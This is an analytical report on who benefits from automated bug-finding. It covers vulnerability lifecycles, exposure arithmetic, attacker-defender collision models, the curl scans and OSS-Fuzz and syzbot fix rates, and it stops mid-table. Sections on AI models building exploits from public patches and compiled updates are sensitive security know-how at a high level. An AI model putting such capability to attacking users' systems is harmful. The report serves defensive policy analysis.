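# Which features of a codebase decide who benefits from automated vulnerability discovery

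## What happens between finding a bug and every user being safe from it?

Automated vulnerability discovery means using programs to find security flaws in other programs. Fuzzing, the older method, runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for failures. AI systems that read and test code have joined it since 2024. *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), reports that by October 2025 these systems had found, confirmed and fixed flaws in real software without human help. Attackers and defenders can both use such tools. Which side gains depends heavily on what happens after a flaw is found, because somebody still has to write a fix, and the fix has to reach every machine that runs the program.

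A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an attacker do something they should not be able to do, such as read private files or take over a computer. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a weakness is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it to damage "confidentiality, integrity, or availability". Many bugs are annoying but do not meet this definition. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to achieve an attacker's aim. A proof of concept only shows that the flaw is real, for example by making the program crash.

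### The life of one bug

Suppose a small library for opening photos is free for anyone to build into their own software. It has two unpaid maintainers, who review, fix and release its code. In 2017, one of them writes a few lines that mishandle a rare kind of damaged image. The next release includes the mistake, so anyone who notices it could now exploit it. As far as the maintainers know, nobody exploits it for nine years.

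In 2026 a security researcher's tool flags the lines. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix yet, usually because the maintainers don't know about it. (Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term more narrowly, for flaws that attackers exploited before a public patch.) Her discovery alone doesn't reveal the flaw to anyone else. But an attacker with a similar tool may find it too, which security people call a collision, and neither finder would know about the other.

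She then checks that the flaw is real by building a proof of concept. Turning that into a working exploit can take much more skill. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on 18 security flaws in the Firefox browser in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, and the strongest model produced a proof of concept for 14 of them but a working exploit for only eight. Still, a leaked proof of concept would spare an attacker one of the harder steps.

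Next she writes to the maintainers privately. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder withholds the details until a fix exists or a deadline passes, commonly after 90 days. The period of secrecy is called the embargo. Many projects keep a public list of known problems, and a finder can accidentally reveal the bug to everyone by posting it there. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites work by Pan and colleagues on public problem reports that CVE records later referred to. Of these reports, 39.9% contained the steps of an attack, and the median report was posted 13 days before the official disclosure.

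Next, the maintainers triage the report, which means deciding whether it is true, whether it is a security matter and how serious it is. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how this works at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Seven experienced maintainers received three or four security reports a week and dismissed most of them. Each assessment took from hours to several days. The photo library has two maintainers, who have only evenings and weekends for this work.

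The fix gives attackers their first chance to learn about a flaw without finding it themselves. Open projects usually test a change in public before they release it, so anyone can compare the code before and after and work out what was wrong. curl's maintainers put fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws into the public code without mentioning security. They hold back fixes for serious flaws until about 48 hours before a release, and cannot easily hold them longer because their whole testing system runs on public code. Firefox's security fixes also appeared in public code before release in 2011, when *How Open Should Open Source Be?* traced them from that code, through the release branches, to users' machines. A flaw is called an N-day once its fix or details are public but many users remain unpatched.

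The developers then release the fixed version, generally with a CVE record, which is an entry in the public international list of known vulnerabilities. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, often the software's own makers, issue these records. The curl maintainers publish the record and the release on the same day, about a week after privately warning the people who package curl for operating systems. The record helps system administrators work out what to update, but attackers can also read it.

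Those packagers are downstream of the original project (the upstream), as are all the distributions, commercial products and devices that copy or build on its code. Each has to take the fix and ship it again. Beer (2022) describes how Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, reported five flaws in Arm's Mali graphics driver in June and July 2022. Arm had fixed them and published the corrected code by August, but each affected phone stayed vulnerable until its manufacturer adopted the fix. Google (2023) found a series of such cases across Android in 2022, in which an attacker could get the effect of a zero-day from a flaw that upstream had already fixed.

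Finally, the user either installs the patch or remains vulnerable. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 8.4 million Windows machines through vulnerabilities disclosed between 2008 and 2012. Half of the vulnerable machines had the patch within 27 days when updates were silent, and within 41 days when the user had to act. Some users patched one program but kept another that contained the same faulty code. Patching hosted software is simpler because, as CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* points out, a company that runs its own program for its customers can deploy a fix as soon as it has one.

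The order of events varies more for real vulnerabilities than the photo library example suggests. Cyentia's *Kenna Prioritization to Prediction v6*, an older study of 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, found that only 16% followed the most common order. For more than half, exploit code already existed when the CVE record was published.

### Counting the days

If an attacker first has a working exploit for a vulnerability on date $A$, and a user starts running the fix on date $I$, the user's exposure is $\max(0,\ I - A)$ days. A user who is running the fix before any exploit exists has zero exposure.

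In an invented timeline for the photo library, the maintainers receive the report on day 0 and add the fix to the public code on day 30, so the patch latency, the time from report to fix, is 30 days. They release the fixed version on day 50, a release lag of 20 days. Ana's computer updates automatically on day 51, and Ben updates his by hand on day 110, so their deployment lags, the time from release to installation, are 1 and 60 days. Adding the release lag gives the patch gap, the time from public fix to installation, which is 21 days for Ana and 80 for Ben, though how much that gap matters depends on the attacker.

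| When an attacker has a working exploit | Ana's exposure | Ben's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Day 80, a month after the release | 0 days | 30 days |
| Day 31, a day after the fix appears in public code | 20 days | 79 days |
| 100 days before the report, by finding the bug independently | 151 days | 210 days |

Automated discovery benefits a user if it leaves them with less total exposure, across all the bugs in the software they run, than they would have had without it. The table shows how it can help or harm a user. If no attacker would ever have found the photo bug independently, then the public fix gave the attacker in the middle row an exploit, and the researcher's report led to 20 days of exposure for Ana and 79 for Ben. If an attacker already had the bug, as in the bottom row, the exposure ended only because she reported it.

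*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) discusses a 2015 framework that defines an organisation's time of exposure as the time between the vendor releasing a fix and the organisation installing it. This is easier for the organisation to measure, but it leaves out the days before a fix exists and includes days when no attacker had an exploit.

Exposure is hard to measure from the date an exploit first exists, because attackers hide that date. For this reason, CERT/CC leaves "exploit exists" out of its model and records only public exploits and observed attacks, both of which can come late. Exposure measured from the first observed attack is therefore a minimum. Other dates are often missing too. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a patch date for 15.7% of them, and for none could they find the date it was reported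 to the vendor. Patch installation dates stay inside each organisation.

Exposure also measures the opportunity for harm, not harm itself. Most users are never attacked through most flaws. Attackers used only 6% of the 473 exploited vulnerabilities in Cyentia's data against more than one in a hundred organisations.

### Two websites in July 2026

On Friday 17 July 2026 the makers of WordPress, a program that runs websites, released an emergency fix for a flaw that let an anonymous attacker take over a standard installation. The first attacks came about 90 minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). WordPress took the unusual step of forcing the fix onto sites through its automatic update system. Owners of sites that didn't get the fix this way had to log in and press a button to install it.

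One such site might update itself an hour after the release, while the owner of another is away for the weekend and installs the update on Monday 20 July. That day, Ullrich (2026) told readers of *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* to stop reading and check their sites. Counting from the first observed attacks, the second site is exposed for just under three days and the first not at all, although both ran the same program with the same flaw and the maintainers made the fix available to both equally quickly.

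Many other organisations were in the second owner's position. Expert Insights' *WordPress Force-Pushes Fix For WP2Shell* cites the security firm Wiz's finding that 60% of organisations running WordPress had at least one vulnerable copy when the news broke, and that the share roughly halved within 24 hours. That is faster than the patching Nappa and colleagues measured, but about 30% of these organisations still had a vulnerable copy a day after the attacks began. Updating late also does not remove an attacker who has already got in, so investigators told owners to look for unfamiliar administrator accounts whether or not they had patched.

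### Which dates AI can move

AI can let attackers exploit a bug sooner by finding it independently. A defender used AI to find the WordPress flaw this way. CyberInsider's *AI helped uncover WordPress wp2shell RCE now exploited in attacks* recounts that Adam Kues, a researcher at the firm Searchlight Cyber, pointed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at a clean copy of the WordPress code and told it not to consult change logs or compare patches. An attacker who had run the same search first would have had an exploit before any fix existed. Both websites would then have been exposed, and automatic updating could have shortened the exposure but not prevented it.

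The other way is to work back from the public fix. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave models the code changes from 18 Firefox fixes and nothing from the private reports. Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, produced its first working exploit in just under an hour, when the Firefox release containing that fix would still have been 18 days away. The test used only the browser's JavaScript engine, so an attack on a real user would have taken more work. Even so, the top row of the photo library's table, where Ana was safe because exploits used to take weeks, now becomes the middle row.

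Hiding the source code slows attackers less than defenders might hope. Security fixes usually reach users as compiled updates, which attackers can compare with the previous version to find what changed. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, is based on this fact. Without source code, the AI model Mythos Preview built eight exploits when tested on 21 Windows flaws, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

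Defenders can use the same abilities at more points along the way. AI can find the bug before an attacker does, weed out false reports during triage, write and test the fix, and adapt it for older versions still in use (a backport). The benefit depends on which step gets faster. If AI cuts the photo library's patch latency from 30 days to 5 and every later step takes as long as before, Ana and Ben each gain 25 days against an attacker who already had the bug. They gain nothing against one who waits for the public fix, because the exploit also arrives 25 days earlier, and their exposures stay at 20 and 79 days. Cutting the release lag from 20 days to 2 would reduce Ana's exposure to 2 days and Ben's to 61. Most of Ben's exposure comes from his own delay in installing the update, which a faster fix upstream can't shorten.

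*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, security depends on the relative speed of attack, discovery and patching, and AI speeds up both attackers and defenders. In its numerical example, AI made patching faster but left discovery as the bottleneck, and the expected number of exploits went from finite to unbounded. This single example uses chosen numbers, so it shows that the outcome is possible but gives little evidence of how common it is.

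Several features of a project and its users set these dates:

- Maintainer capacity is the number of reports that the people in charge can triage and fix. When reports outrun it, the fix date slips for every user.
- Patch latency matters most when an attacker may already hold the bug.
- Release lag and deployment lag matter most when attackers learn from the fix. Copies downstream add further lags of their own.
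- Memory safety is a property of languages such as Rust or Java that rules out reading or writing memory wrongly, barring code marked as unsafe. It removes a whole class of vulnerabilities before anyone can race to find them.
- Disclosure rules decide who hears of a flaw during the embargo, and when everybody else does.
- Source visibility affects how easily outsiders of either kind can find a bug, and how early they can see its fix.

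## When does finding more bugs leave attackers with fewer?

Whether the researcher's report helped or harmed Ana and Ben depended on whether an attacker would have found the photo library's bug anyway. Nobody can check this for a single bug, but across a whole program the question becomes how often attackers and defenders find the same bugs. If a program has few enough bugs for defenders to find most of them, attackers will mostly find ones that defenders already know about. If it has a practically endless number, the two sides will rarely find the same bug, and a better tool will give each side more bugs that the other hasn't found.

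### A model with 100 bugs

Suppose a program has $N$ bugs, and attackers and defenders each find any given bug with probability $p$, independently of each other. A bug is a zero-day in the attackers' hands if they found it (probability $p$) and the defenders missed it (probability $1-p$). On average, then, the number of bugs that attackers alone hold is

$$N \cdot p \cdot (1-p)$$

For $N = 100$ this gives:

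| Share each side finds | Bugs attackers find | Of those, defenders also find | Attackers alone hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 95% | 95 | 90.25 | 4.75 |

Attackers find 19 times as many bugs at $p = 0.95$ as at $p = 0.05$, but end up with the same number of zero-days. Improving a tool that both sides use equally well adds to the attackers' stock until $p$ reaches 0.5, the worst point for defenders, and shrinks it after that.

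Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, derive the same curve from effort. In their model, each unit of effort finds one bug until none remain, so an attacker who puts in $A$ units against a defender who puts in $D$ expects $\min(N,A)\cdot(N-\min(N,D))/N$ zero-days. If both put in the same amount, this reduces to the formula above, with $p$ as effort divided by $N$. They compare this to an invasion. When both armies are small, the defender's line has gaps and the attacker can concentrate on one of them, but a large enough defending army can cover the whole border. Better discovery tools act like extra effort on both sides, so in this model they help attackers first and defenders later.

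Two people searching the same code with the same tool will probably find many of the same bugs, which helps defenders. Let $c$ be the correlation between the two sides' finds, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means both sides always find the same bugs. The chance that both find a given bug rises from $p^2$ to $p^2 + c\,p(1-p)$. Subtracting this from $p$ and multiplying by $N$ gives the number of bugs that only attackers find, $N \cdot p \cdot (1-p) \cdot (1-c)$. At $c = 0.5$, this number peaks at 12.5 instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought the bugs found by highly optimised tools might well overlap more than those found by people, so they called the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

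The two sides' finds are also correlated when some bugs are easier to find than others. Suppose 50 of the 100 bugs are easy, and each side finds 90% of those but only 5% of the other 50. Each side finds nearly half of all the bugs, but attackers alone hold about seven, rather than the 25 they would hold if all the bugs were equally easy to find. If a new tool then lets each side find 99% of the easy bugs and half of the hard ones, attackers alone hold about 13. A program can therefore be past the worst point for one generation of tools and become more dangerous again with the next.

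The model treats every bug defenders find as already fixed on every machine, which is its biggest omission. If defenders fixed only half of what they found, attackers at $p = 0.95$ would have about 50 usable bugs instead of five. The model also assumes that nobody writes new bugs. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win in the long run only if they find most of the bugs in their systems and do so faster than programmers add new ones. Counting bugs may also understate the danger, because one good bug can be enough. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies the argument to AI, argues that defenders have to look for every bug, while attackers can use any that defenders missed.

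### Did bug-finding drain the supply before AI?

In 2004 Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that the defenders' searching might be doing no good. (A journal version followed in 2005.) Attackers learn about a bug from its public fix, and the resulting break-ins have some cost $C_{pub}$. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the bug too. Suppose this happens with probability $p_r$. Users then suffer a period of secret attacks, costing $C_{priv}$, followed by the same public ones. Reporting the bug lowers the expected cost only if

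$$p_r\,(C_{priv} + C_{pub}) > C_{pub}$$

If attackers have a one in ten chance of finding the bug, reporting it reduces the expected damage only if secret attacks would do more than nine times as much damage as public ones.

Rescorla estimated $p_r$ from how quickly the rate of discovery fell. If a program has few bugs left, discoveries should slow down, and each remaining bug should have a good chance of being found soon. He took vulnerabilities from ICAT, a US government index, and dated each one from the earliest affected version, which left him with 1,391 usable records. He found no reliable slowdown in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped bugs by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. He then pooled all the records, which he knew would exaggerate any depletion, and still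 got a half-life of 2.5 or about 3.5 years (the paper gives both figures). Severe bugs ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

This evidence is weakened by the fact that nobody recorded how hard people were looking. A steady rate of discovery could come from an endless supply of bugs, or from more and more people searching a shrinking supply. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) gives some reason to worry about this, because it found that the number of people committing security fixes in Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of fixes. Rescorla did not think his data proved that bug-finding was useless. He also pointed out that wider automatic patching would lower $C_{pub}$ and make reporting more attractive.

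In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with a study of a single operating system, using more accurate dates for when each bug entered the code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritised security, so if bug discovery wasn't slowing there, it probably wasn't slowing in less careful projects either. ICAT often failed to list old versions as vulnerable, which made bugs look newer than they were, so Ozment and Schechter traced each bug back through the source code history.

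People reported 140 OpenBSD vulnerabilities between May 1998 and November 2005, and 87 of these were already in the code when the study began. Reports of these old bugs fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Of the seven statistical models Ozment and Schechter tried, only one fitted acceptably. It implied that people had found 67.6% of the old bugs by the end. Depletion was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for the old bugs, and slower than in Ozment's first reply to Rescorla, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, which used less data. Like Rescorla's figures, OpenBSD's don't account for changes in attention, so reports may have fallen because people were looking elsewhere. The 67.6% also covers only bugs that people could find with the methods of the time.

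Later data support the decline in old code. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 onwards. Vulnerabilities per line of code fell in both projects, but code new to each release did not get steadily safer. Firefox also had far more left to find. At a given time, it contained an average of about 46 bugs per million lines that somebody later found, against about four in OpenBSD.

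A project's supply of bugs probably shrinks if its code stays mostly the same and people keep searching it. In OpenBSD, for example, at least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed in 7.5 years. A project that replaces its code quickly keeps adding new bugs, and its defenders may never get past the worst point on the curve.

### How often do two people find the same bug?

Collisions, where defenders find bugs that attackers already hold, give a more direct measurement. If defenders find a share $r$ of those bugs, attackers keep $N \cdot p \cdot (1-r)$ zero-days. With independent searching, $r$ equals $p$, so a low collision rate means defenders have covered little of the supply. Correlated searching pushes $r$ above $p$, which is good for defenders but makes the remaining supply look smaller than it is.

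The best-known estimate of how often outsiders rediscover a vulnerability comes from Ablon and Bogart's RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They used data on a private group's stock of zero-day exploits to estimate that outsiders independently found about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities per year. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its vulnerability became public. These figures depend heavily on the period measured. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the chance of rediscovery within 90 days at under 1%, while 40% of the group's vulnerabilities became public over the life of the dataset.

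The dataset was small and perhaps unusual, as Lawfare points out, and it can't show how many of the bugs another attacker had secretly found. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, from the zero-day supplier Exodus, saw an average shelf life closer to one year.

Researchers at Harvard got higher numbers from public bug trackers. According to CyberScoop, their first dataset held 4,307 serious flaws in Firefox, Android, Chromium and the encryption library OpenSSL. They looked for records that developers had marked as duplicates or merged. They first reported, in Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, that 15% to 20% of the flaws were found independently by at least two people within a year. A critic objected that developers merge records for other reasons, so a merge does not show that two people found the same bug. *What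 You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the original paper. The October revision, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), put the overall rate at 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

The RAND and Harvard figures measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. People who report to the same tracker often want the same rewards and have similar ideas about where to look. A group that keeps exploits for its own use has a reason to prefer bugs that others will miss, and its collision rate is closer to the one that matters for the model. If the collision rate between attackers and defenders were 6% to 22%, attackers would keep 78% to 94% of their zero-days. At those rates, most bug searching before AI was on the part of the curve where better tools for everyone help attackers.

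*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) concluded that discovering and patching bugs in Chromium and Firefox made attackers' searches harder. It used the probability of rediscovery to estimate how difficult the bugs were to find. If the easiest bugs attract the most finders, fixing those first removes more of the attackers' opportunities than the average collision rate suggests.

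People already disagreed in 2004 about how often attackers and defenders find the same bugs. One reader told Rescorla that in his experience other people were very likely to find the same bugs he did, and Rescorla agreed that the question was open and needed more study. AI may increase the overlap because many people now search with the same few models. OpenAI's scanner Codex Security independently flagged code matching four of six vulnerabilities that the developers of dnsmasq, a small networking program, later fixed in one release. That would be a collision rate of two-thirds, but six bugs are far too few to settle how often finds overlap.

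### From sparse to dense searching

When finding a bug took days of skilled work, attackers and defenders could each examine only a small part of the world's code. Fuzzing only partly changed this, because somebody has to set it up for each part of a program, and each further bug tends to take more effort to find. AI systems need much less preparation. One researcher argued in 2026 that they are moving discovery from sparse sampling, where the two sides rarely find the same bugs, to dense sampling, where defenders could find nearly every bug and leave attackers with almost no zero-days.

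The same researcher guessed that Claude Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and fuzzing, had found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. The researcher reasoned that nobody had ever searched most of this code for vulnerabilities, and that severe ones are often easy to spot for someone reading the right lines. If the guess is right, no later model could find as many old severe vulnerabilities there.

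Even if the guess is correct, the benefit depends on who else has the tool. If defenders find and fix 75% of 100 bugs while attackers still find only 5%, attackers hold about one zero-day, down from nearly five when both sides were at 5%. If attackers also reach 75%, and the finds are independent, they hold about 19, not far below the peak of 25. That figure is likely too high, because attackers who use a similar model would probably find many of the same bugs. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners. Lbath and colleagues found that within months, open-weight models had matched the autonomy of earlier systems at finding and confirming bugs, so the head start may be short.

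It's hard to say how much weight to give the 70 to 80% because nobody has an independent count of the severe bugs that existed at the start, and a model's failure to find more can't provide one. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier (2026) says it is unknown how many vulnerabilities there are and how easily AI can find the subtle ones. He expects AI to clear out the obvious bugs first, which would make the remaining ones more valuable. Attackers might then use them sparingly to avoid detection.

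Public records also don't yet show whether the supply of bugs is running out, and Lbath and colleagues still describe this as an open question. The growing number of old, severe bugs in the 2026 records could mean that defenders are working through a limited backlog, or that they have just started on a very large one.

### Scanning curl again and again

If a program is running out of bugs, repeated scans by different tools should find fewer and fewer. curl is a good test because so many people have already searched it. On 24 August 2026 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, posted that Anthropic's Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. The security company AISLE then ran its own system, and the next day Stenberg counted 29 reports from it. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six of them as vulnerabilities with CVE records, all Low severity.

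This account comes from *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026). Fort works for AISLE, and his "six to zero" comparison is a little unfair because Mythos had already found a curl vulnerability in the spring and was now searching for what remained. The test was otherwise fairly clean, since Stenberg published the empty results before AISLE started and curl's maintainers decided which reports counted.

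Another scan followed in the autumn, after curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic searches important open-source projects. On 5 November, the maintainers received an email reporting 45 vulnerabilities, of which Anthropic rated one Medium and 44 Low. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the maintainers confirmed five of the 45 (11.1%) and rated all five Low. They judged another 36 to be real bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it described.

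So the August scans had not found all of curl's bugs. One company's tool had nothing more to report in August, but another scan by the same company found 41 real problems in November. Stenberg didn't know which model the service uses, and curl had released a new version in between, so it is unclear how much of this came from a better search and how much from changes in the code. The five confirmed vulnerabilities are also hard to compare with the six from August, because curl had been raising its threshold for Low severity and some of the 36 ordinary bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities under the old one.

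The severity of the finds is better news for curl's users. None of the 11 confirmed vulnerabilities from these two rounds was rated above Low, and Stenberg describes the November problems as theoretical ones that users had never run into. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if defenders had already found most of the serious bugs that current tools can reach, while minor ones remained plentiful. A stronger tool could still find serious bugs that all of these scans missed. curl has also had unusually close attention for years, so a program that nobody has scanned may still have many serious bugs that current tools can find.

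Stenberg thought that if curl had not asked for the scan, somebody else would probably have found these bugs and reported them separately. If he is right, collisions in curl are now common, and an attacker who finds a bug there can't count on keeping it for 6.9 years. The maintainers still have to fix the bugs, however, and 11 of those reported remained unfixed thirteen days after the email arrived.

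## What did two decades of fuzzing show?

Fuzzing let attackers and defenders find bugs cheaply and automatically long before AI systems could read code. Anyone can download the main fuzzers, and Google has run them continuously on important open-source projects since 2016. Fuzzing is the closest precedent for AI bug-finding because defenders searched early and on a huge scale, and public records show which of the reported bugs developers fixed.

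### How a fuzzer works

A fuzzer only produces strings of bytes, so to fuzz the photo library, a maintainer must first write a small function, called a harness or fuzz target, that passes those bytes to the code for opening images. The fuzzer can test only the code that the harness reaches. The maintainer also supplies a few ordinary photos as starting inputs.

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning that they record which parts of the program each input causes to run. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the loop:

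1. Pick an input from the pool.
2. Change it at random, for example by flipping a bit.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which code ran.
4. If the program fails, save the input and report a bug.
5. If it doesn't fail but reaches code that no earlier input reached, add the new input to the pool.
6. Start again.

Step 5 makes this much more effective than random guessing. Random bytes almost never form a valid photo with one damaged field. But if a small change gets a file past the library's first check, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further, which may get it past the second check.

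Many memory errors have no visible effect. A library that reads one byte past the end of an image may get a harmless value and keep running. Developers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, which adds checks to its memory accesses and stops it at the first invalid one. Other sanitizers catch the use of uninitialised memory, or two parts of a program changing the same data at once. Maintainers can then run the saved input as a proof of concept.

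### From random input to OSS-Fuzz and syzbot

Barton Miller and colleagues coined the word "fuzz" around 1990 for a tool that fed random input to Unix utilities. AFL, which Michal Zalewski released in 2013, popularized coverage-guided fuzzing. The next year, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that could leak a server's private keys and had been in the code for two years. It is now a standard example of a bug that fuzzing can find.

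Google launched OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects, in December 2016. By May 2025, it had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. Google's syzbot has fuzzed the Linux kernel since 2017. *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023) reports that syzbot had made about 17,000 findings and sent about 6,000 of them to the main kernel mailing list. Developers had resolved more than 4,800. *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes* (Nogikh, 2026) puts the number of new findings at around 1,500 a year.

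Most of these bugs are not vulnerabilities. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) reports that OSS-Fuzz classed 21% of the bugs it found as security-related. In Ding and Le Goues's data, at least 52% of bugs mainly made a program crash or stall, and only 2% were overflows that write to memory, which can let an attacker run their own code.

Half of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found had been in the code for five days or less, so many of them probably never reached a release or put users at risk. But many projects had long quiet periods followed by a burst of bug reports, which could overwhelm the people who had to fix the bugs.

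### Why did developers fix 71% of one programme's reports and 26% of the other's?

Lbath and colleagues found that developers fixed 71% of 23,907 OSS-Fuzz reports within 90 days, compared with 26% of 8,387 syzbot reports from 2019 to 2023. Ding and Le Goues, who collected the OSS-Fuzz data, give 90%, but they count only bugs that were eventually fixed. Google runs both programmes and both use coverage-guided fuzzing, so much of the difference probably comes from the software being tested and how the reports are handled.

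A project's own developers choose to join OSS-Fuzz, write the harnesses, and receive the reports privately at first. A project that does this already has developers with some time and interest, and might have fixed more of its bugs under any scheme. Kernel developers don't have to sign up for syzbot, which sends its reports to the kernel mailing lists automatically, according to Google's *syzbot* documentation.

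Some of those reports have no clear owner. Biggers (2022) pointed out in *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?* that the kernel had 888 open syzbot reports in June 2022, 577 of them more than a year old. Some had gone to the wrong place, and some might never have reached the current maintainers, who had taken over that part of the kernel after the reports were sent.

Other reports reached the right person, who didn't think they were worth the time. Kernel developers argued about this in July 2026 in a mailing-list thread called *Policy regarding linux-next only changes*. Theodore Tso (2026) wrote that the syzbot bugs Tso saw required administrator privileges, a maliciously corrupted file system or similarly unusual conditions. Tetsuo Handa (2026) replied that minor bugs matter because they can stop the fuzzer from finding critical ones elsewhere. Ding and Le Goues found the same problem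 in OSS-Fuzz, where 11% of the bugs they checked for it were blocking further fuzzing. Developers took a median of 12 days to fix these, compared with four for other bugs. Someone later argued in the kernel thread that not every bug is worth fixing and that anyone who disagrees should persuade companies to pay for the work. The person who responded complained that maintainers stayed silent even when sent a finished fix. At least part of the kernel's backlog was therefore waiting for review, which a better patch-writing tool would not provide.

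Reproducible test cases may explain much of the gap. In OSS-Fuzz, developers eventually fixed 88% of the bugs they could trigger reliably but only 14% of the flaky ones, which crash the program on some runs and not on others. Flaky bugs made up 13% of the total. They may be far more common in kernels, where many things happen at once. Ding and Le Goues cite a project that fuzzed commercial versions of the Linux kernel and could reproduce only 41 of its 132 bugs. If OSS-Fuzz had the same proportion of flaky bugs and its fix rate for each type didn't change, its overall fix rate would fall from 78% to about 37%. This is a rough calculation based on one small kernel project, and it covers eventual fixes rather than fixes within 90 days.

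Severity explains less of the variation in how quickly bugs get fixed. OSS-Fuzz projects fixed dangerous memory-writing overflows in a median of 2.8 days, compared with 5.3 days for all fixed bugs, but they fixed memory leaks, which are usually minor, even faster.

Some of the gap may come from how syzbot counts bugs. OSS-Fuzz discards duplicates before it files a report. syzbot merges crashes that look alike, but one mistake can cause several crashes that look different, and a fix may then close only one of the reports. A bug also stays open until its fix is recorded in syzbot and has reached every version syzbot tracks. Biggers noted that old reports often described bugs that somebody had already fixed.

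It is also unclear which findings Lbath and colleagues included in their 8,387. Syzbot had sent only about 6,000 findings to the main kernel list by 2023, so the 8,387 may include some that few developers ever saw. The share resolved depends heavily on which findings are counted. If the 4,800 resolved findings were all among the 6,000 sent to that list, developers eventually dealt with 80% of those, about the same as for OSS-Fuzz. But the 4,800 are only 28% of all 17,000 findings.

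The two programmes differ in all these ways, so comparing them can't show how much any one difference matters. A study of 2,269 syzbot bugs, which Ding and Le Goues cite, allows a better comparison because the fuzzing system was the same throughout. The median time to fix was 38 days in Linux and under 20 in the BSD family of operating systems. This suggests that the project receiving the reports matters, although the BSD kernels also differ from Linux in their code and in how many reports they get.

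Public reports of unfixed bugs can help attackers. syzbot posts to mailing lists that anyone can read, and OSS-Fuzz normally publishes a bug after 90 days whether or not there is a fix. Ding and Le Goues counted 5,148 public, unfixed bugs, which had been open for a median of 437 days. About half were flaky and many others were minor, so few would have been much use to an attacker. But some reports matter. Fuzzing found one Android flaw about two years before attackers used it.

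### What does more computing power buy?

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how bug-finding grows with the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on nearly 300 open-source programs. They then simulated larger fleets by shrinking the recorded times, as if each machine instantly shared its progress with all the others. In the simulation, 512 machines would need less than a minute to cause the failures that one machine took almost six hours to cause. But finding each additional new bug required multiplying the number of machines by a roughly constant factor.

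The reason is that some bugs are far easier to hit than others. If a random input triggers bug $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of bugs found after $n$ inputs is

$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right]$$

If one input in a million triggers a bug, a fuzzer needs about a million inputs to find it, and twice as many machines will find it in half the time. The next bug might need two million inputs and the one after that four million. When bugs are spread out like this, each doubling of effort finds about the same number of new bugs, $b$.

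We can use this to compare two sides with different budgets. Suppose defenders try $D$ inputs and fix everything they find, and attackers independently try $A$ inputs with the same fuzzer. Together they find what one fuzzer would find in $D + A$ inputs, so the number of bugs that attackers alone hold is

$$S(D + A) - S(D) \approx b \cdot \log_2\left(1 + \frac{A}{D}\right)$$

In an example from Böhme and Falk, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five new critical ones in a month. That is about 0.75 bugs per doubling. An attacker who runs the same fuzzer for a month, after Google has fixed the five, would get:

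| Attacker's machines, compared with Google's 2.5 million | Critical bugs only the attacker finds |
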